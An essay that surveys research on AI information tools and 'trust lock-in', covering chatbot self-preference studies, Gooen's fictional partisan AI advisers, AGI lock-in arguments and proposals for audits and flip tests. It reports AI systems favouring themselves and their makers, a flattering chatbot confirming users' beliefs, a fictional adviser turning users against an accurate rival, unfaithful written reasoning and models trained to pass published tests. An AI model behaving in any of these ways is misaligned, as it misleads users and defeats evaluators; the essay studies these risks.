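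Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave chatbots a list of good words, such as "wonderful", and bad words, such as "terrible", and asked them to write one of two AI models' names after each word. When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each matched their own name with good words and their rivals' names with bad ones for an average of between 87% and 98% of the words.

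GPT-4o's preference disappeared in the version for developers, which lacked the usual instruction telling the model it is ChatGPT. The preference returned when the researchers added that instruction. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time. The bias therefore seems to depend on an instruction that the company controls.

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to recommend an AI assistant, which is closer to what a user might ask than matching words is. Anthropic's models named the company's own assistant, Claude, in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. This favouritism did not extend to other products. Google's models recommended Google Search and the Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did.

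The models in this study also often recommended products other than the market leader. When asked to name a search engine, they most often named Google, but when asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, they most often chose DuckDuckGo, a much smaller rival. The same kind of change happened in 26 of 42 product categories, which suggests that AI advice does not always protect the market leader.

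In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to choose between ten products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. One product came from a real brand and the other nine from brands the researchers had invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. A cautious shopper might do the same, since nothing else distinguished the products. But a new information tool could face the same disadvantage as the invented brands if it launched after developers had collected a model's training data.

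These results support part of the third step. AI assistants tend to favour themselves, at least when asked about AI assistants. None of the three studies measured whether this keeps anyone from switching to another assistant, and people who ask one chatbot which chatbot to use may be rare. The evidence for the first two steps is better. In Li and Aral's experiment, invented popularity ratings raised trust in AI answers, and the Bing experiment found that some people stay with a search engine because they misjudge its rival.

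### Why early habits of judgement might last

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden suggests why how a society uses AI to find out what is true might depend on how it starts doing so. He calls his reasons plausible but less solid than his case that the subject is important.

One reason trust lock-in could last is that poor judgement can sustain itself. People often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear, but someone with poor tools can't easily tell which tools are better. Suppose a town council relies on an AI adviser that mistakes confident writing for good evidence. If the council asks it to compare three possible replacements, it will recommend the one that writes most confidently. A council that started with a good adviser would follow the same procedure, choose from the same products, and end up with another good one.

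People may also be more willing to adopt a method before they know what results it will give. Finnveden calls this a veil of ignorance. Two political parties might agree today to let an AI forecaster estimate the effects of tax cuts, because each expects the forecasts to prove it right. Once the forecasts contradict one party, that party has a reason to reject the method. A country that adopts the forecaster before the argument starts may keep it, while one that waits may never adopt it. This is path dependence in the strict sense. But the losing party could still abandon the forecaster later, so agreeing early makes the forecaster more likely to last but doesn't guarantee it.

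Finnveden also thinks much depends on what AI companies choose to work on and who gets the results. The companies might put steady effort into forecasting and strategic analysis, or use their systems almost entirely for technical research. He would like companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. He admits that he may be able to imagine both futures only because of his ignorance.

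Such spirals have usually met resistance. Forethought's *AI impacts on epistemics* (2026), by Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar, notes that anyone who wants to distort a society's beliefs needs many willing helpers, and that the distortion provokes opposition. People also learn to distrust sources that mislead them. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar argue that AI could weaken both forms of resistance by replacing the human helpers and by changing the information around people faster than they can adapt.

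It could also strengthen them. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, who think either outcome is possible, give the example of software that traces where a claim came from. Politicians might respond with subtler language, but they would find it hard to fake a claim's origin, so readers would still be better off.

### Rival groups with their own AI

The argument so far concerns a future in which everyone trusts the same tool. Gooen (2025), in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, describes a future in which no single tool gains everyone's trust. He labels the sketch speculative fiction and sets it in 2028.

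In the story, each political camp has its own AI adviser, but the most accurate adviser belongs to no camp. Some academics and hedge funds use it, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and the public hates some of its views. Evaluations show that it is the best, but hardly anyone cares. One rival has become particularly good at making users distrust the accurate adviser.

People then let their advisers bet against one another. At first the accurate adviser wins. But its rivals soon agree with it about precise, short-term facts and develop worldviews in which the remaining bets are unimportant or impossible to settle. The camps compete for people who haven't yet chosen an adviser, because converting a committed user is much harder. Eventually most people defer to one adviser for good.

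Gooen's story isn't evidence, but it shows that trust lock-in doesn't require a dominant tool or an early lead. People could stay loyal to whichever adviser tells them what they like to hear, much as Chandra and colleagues' flattering chatbot made simulated users certain of whatever they already suspected. Having several AI systems therefore doesn't by itself prevent lock-in. Local systems outperformed a global one in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, but they specialised by subject, whereas the systems in Gooen's story specialise by political loyalty.

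Gooen thinks that beliefs change values more than values change beliefs. He therefore finds it odd that people who study the long-term future have written so much about value lock-in and so little about belief lock-in.

### What lock-in means over millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) use "lock-in" differently from economists. A feature of the future is locked in at a certain moment if people could not have predicted its long-run outcome before then, but a very well-informed observer could largely predict it afterwards. The outcome need not be worse than the alternatives, so a democracy that was almost certain to last would count, as would human extinction. They avoid defining lock-in as a state that nobody can change, because a ruler might be able to change a policy at any time and yet be certain never to want to.

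Their main claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make extreme lock-in possible. They define AGI as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Past regimes have fallen because their leaders died, foreign armies invaded, or new technology favoured different values. Hitler intended his Reich to last a thousand years, but it lasted 12. An institution run by AGI might avoid all three causes of collapse.

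The institution would first have to preserve its goals. Computers can copy data and correct copying errors almost perfectly, so the institution could store a detailed description of its goals in many places, or even a whole artificial mind that could judge new situations.

The institution would also need AI systems that kept pursuing those goals. If it suspected that one of them had drifted, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask what that copy would do. It could also ask many copies and follow the majority.

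Finally, it would have to survive. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could watch for potential rivals and rebuild itself after natural disasters.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and last parts solid. They are less certain about the second, because nobody yet knows how to make an AGI reliably pursue a chosen goal. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by accepting complete stagnation. They think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens. These claims are mostly about what people could do with AGI, not what they will do.

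The philosopher Will MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which responds to the objection that the effects of our actions fade over time unless those actions prevent extinction. He looks for effects that could easily have been different, last for much of civilisation's future, and predictably make it better or worse.

Some of his mechanisms would give people more control over the future. AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. People could live forever, or design the values of the beings that replace them. They could also literally lock in their own beliefs. A religious zealot, for example, might choose never to doubt again, whatever evidence appeared.

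Other mechanisms would remove sources of change. One country might become so powerful that it had no competitors, or scientists might run out of important technologies to discover. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. If that value were the total of three dice, this would be like rolling one of them by 2100. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He gives the figure as his own view and does not derive it from a model, so it is best read as a rough claim that this century will settle much about the future but leave most of it open.

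The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of MacAskill's case in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022). He argues that living for ever doesn't keep values stable, since firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and their values still change. Software doesn't age either, but it stops working properly as everything around it changes. He also doubts that one group will take over the world, and expects that any group that did would meet alien competitors within about a billion years.

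Consulting a fresh copy of the original mind partly answers the objection about values, because no firm can bring back its founders unchanged to settle a dispute. But this works only if the original had the intended goals and could understand a world very different from its own. Finnveden and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every source of drift.

### Whether a few years of misplaced trust could matter

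AI search engines are not among MacAskill's lock-in mechanisms, and no AI search engine is likely to last a million years. A tool that keeps undeserved trust for ten years matters for the very long run only if people make lasting decisions during those years and the tool's faults change what they decide.

Whether the timing fits depends on how fast AI develops. In a short summary of his paper, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. In an intelligence explosion, AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. He expects many of the mechanisms he describes to follow the explosion in quick succession. If the chance is one in three and spread evenly over the decade, a poor tool that holds people's trust for two years has about a 7% chance of still holding it when the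 explosion starts. One that holds it for all ten years has a 33% chance. The difference between two years and ten therefore matters a great deal, even though both are very short on the scale of history.

Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar list some decisions that people may face in this period, such as how to manage AI systems with the wrong goals, whether to give AI systems rights, and how to divide up the resources of space. Bad advice about any of these could do serious harm. For example, people might hand the future to beings that experience nothing if they wrongly concluded that digital minds are conscious, or mistreat vast numbers of beings that can suffer if they wrongly concluded the opposite.

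Finnveden thinks most of the risk of human extinction or AI takeover comes from mistakes, since almost nobody in power wants either. In his 2024 article, he writes that he would more than halve his estimate of the chance of a takeover if he expected people to have reasonable beliefs about the danger.

The decisions also needn't look permanent when people make them. A government might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A bad AI adviser could influence decisions in the first decade and be out of use long before the effects became permanent.

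But there are good reasons to doubt this chain. The people who make the biggest decisions may not rely on the same tools as the public, and they can ask several advisers. They might also leave themselves able to change their decisions later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as elections or moral reflection, which would leave room to correct an early mistake.

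Rapid progress would also shorten the time that incumbents stay dominant. If anyone with enough computing power can use AI to build a strong information tool quickly, a trusted tool will constantly face new rivals. ChatGPT became one of the world's most used information tools within three years, despite Google's dominance of search. Lock-in depends on whether people shift their trust between tools faster than events unfold, and rapid progress would speed up both.

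### Would better tools win?

People might switch to a better tool if they could see its record. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden accept this for forecasting. They expect people to adopt a system that keeps predicting elections and prices more accurately than its rivals, and to worry less that it is subtly misleading, because anyone can check its record.

A good track record still has to come to the attention of people who aren't looking for one, and most Google users in the Bing experiment weren't looking. But governments and investors choose forecasters more carefully than most people choose a search engine, because they lose more from a bad choice.

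The bigger problem is that track records accumulate fastest on the questions that matter least for the very long run. A forecaster can make thousands of predictions about next month, but nobody can check a prediction about the next thousand years in time to use it, and no future event will settle whether a digital mind is conscious. In Gooen's story, the less accurate advisers survive by retreating to questions like these.

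Researchers could extend the reach of track records somewhat. Finnveden suggests training capable models only on old data and testing them on later events. A model trained only on text written before 1990 could make 30-year forecasts, and researchers could score them immediately. This wouldn't help with moral or philosophical questions. For those, epistemic misalignment seems a more serious danger than trust lock-in, because people can't move to a better tool if nobody knows which one is better.

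### Building good tools early

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden want people to start using good information tools early, even if the first versions are imperfect. Early use would reveal problems and get people used to the idea, but it could also cause the lock-in they fear. They reply that some tool will be first anyway, and that it might be worse if the people who worry about lock-in stayed out of the field.

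This is a good reason to compete in a race that is already under way, but a less convincing reason to start the race sooner. If tools improve every year and people tend to stay with the first one they trust, persuading them to choose in 2027 instead of 2029 would leave them with a tool that started out two years behind. Whether that matters depends on whether the tool keeps improving and how easily people can leave it.

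Tools that judge whether claims are true or misleading are the hardest case. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden regard trust lock-in as their main danger, because a tool that most people trusted to settle disputes would have enormous influence. But they also see reasons to build one soon. Doing so now takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. Once AI can supply both, anyone with enough computing power could build one.

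### Audits and independent tests

Their main protection against trust lock-in is to make tools auditable, so that people who disagree about which one deserves trust can inspect how each works and how it has behaved. This should also give developers less reason to build misleading tools.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) say an AI should be able to set out on request its evidence, the tools it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting sources, and what would show its conclusion to be wrong. They acknowledge that current models fall short. The reasoning a model writes out can be a plausible story that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. An audit trail made of such reasoning could increase misplaced trust, as invented reference links did in Li and Aral's experiment.

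Testing a tool's behaviour avoids this problem, because the tester doesn't need to know how the tool works. In his 2024 article, Finnveden proposes that independent evaluators publish how many of an AI's statements are true, debatable or false, and whether it tells different audiences contradictory things. The evaluators could also quiz people on a subject after they have discussed it with the AI. If those people do worse than others, the AI is probably misleading them, even if each of its sentences is accurate.

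Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) suggests "flip tests", in which evaluators change only the company or political party in a question. A fair assistant would judge a privacy policy the same way whether the policy came from the assistant's maker or a competitor. Lehr and colleagues found very large biases in similar experiments, so useful tests of this kind are already possible. But a company could train its models to pass the published versions, so evaluators would have to keep changing them.

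Getting people to act on the results is harder. *Design Sketches* concedes that most people will never look them up, and aims them at journalists and others the public listens to. Tests could help even if nobody read the results, because developers tend to improve whatever they can measure, but this assumes they want to improve. Unreliable sources would have a reason to attack the ratings, or to set up rival ratings that made them look better.

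Finnveden would therefore like institutions with different political affiliations to check the same AI systems, so that most people trust at least one of them. The social network X already uses a related idea, attaching a correction to a post only if readers from across the political spectrum find the correction helpful. Finnveden's proposal is probably the best available answer to Gooen's scenario, since people would find it harder to dismiss a verdict that their own side had also reached. It would fail if people trusted their AI adviser more than any institution.

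### Who should build and judge the tools?

A company may want its information tool to hold people's attention, and a government may want its tool to win votes. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden would prefer builders whose interests match the public's, but recognise that such builders may lack the computing power to make the best tools. As a compromise, they suggest that these builders concentrate on evaluating other people's tools, which could cost much less. The costs look manageable, since *Design Sketches* estimates that an AI could check one public figure's record of past statements for between a few cents and a few hundred dollars.

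Finnveden also suggests a law against paying AI developers to make their systems speak well of you. This would prevent one way of buying trust, but it wouldn't stop a company's assistant from recommending itself, the behaviour Parikh found. Finnveden warns that laws against AI falsehoods could do harm if politicians used them to push their own agendas.

Hanson thinks MacAskill's proposals carry a similar danger, because a central power strong enough to prevent one set of values from taking over could impose its own. A single official body that certified information tools would raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because it could win trust early, turn out not to deserve it and be hard to replace. Several competing evaluators would be safer, although people would then have to decide which one to believe.
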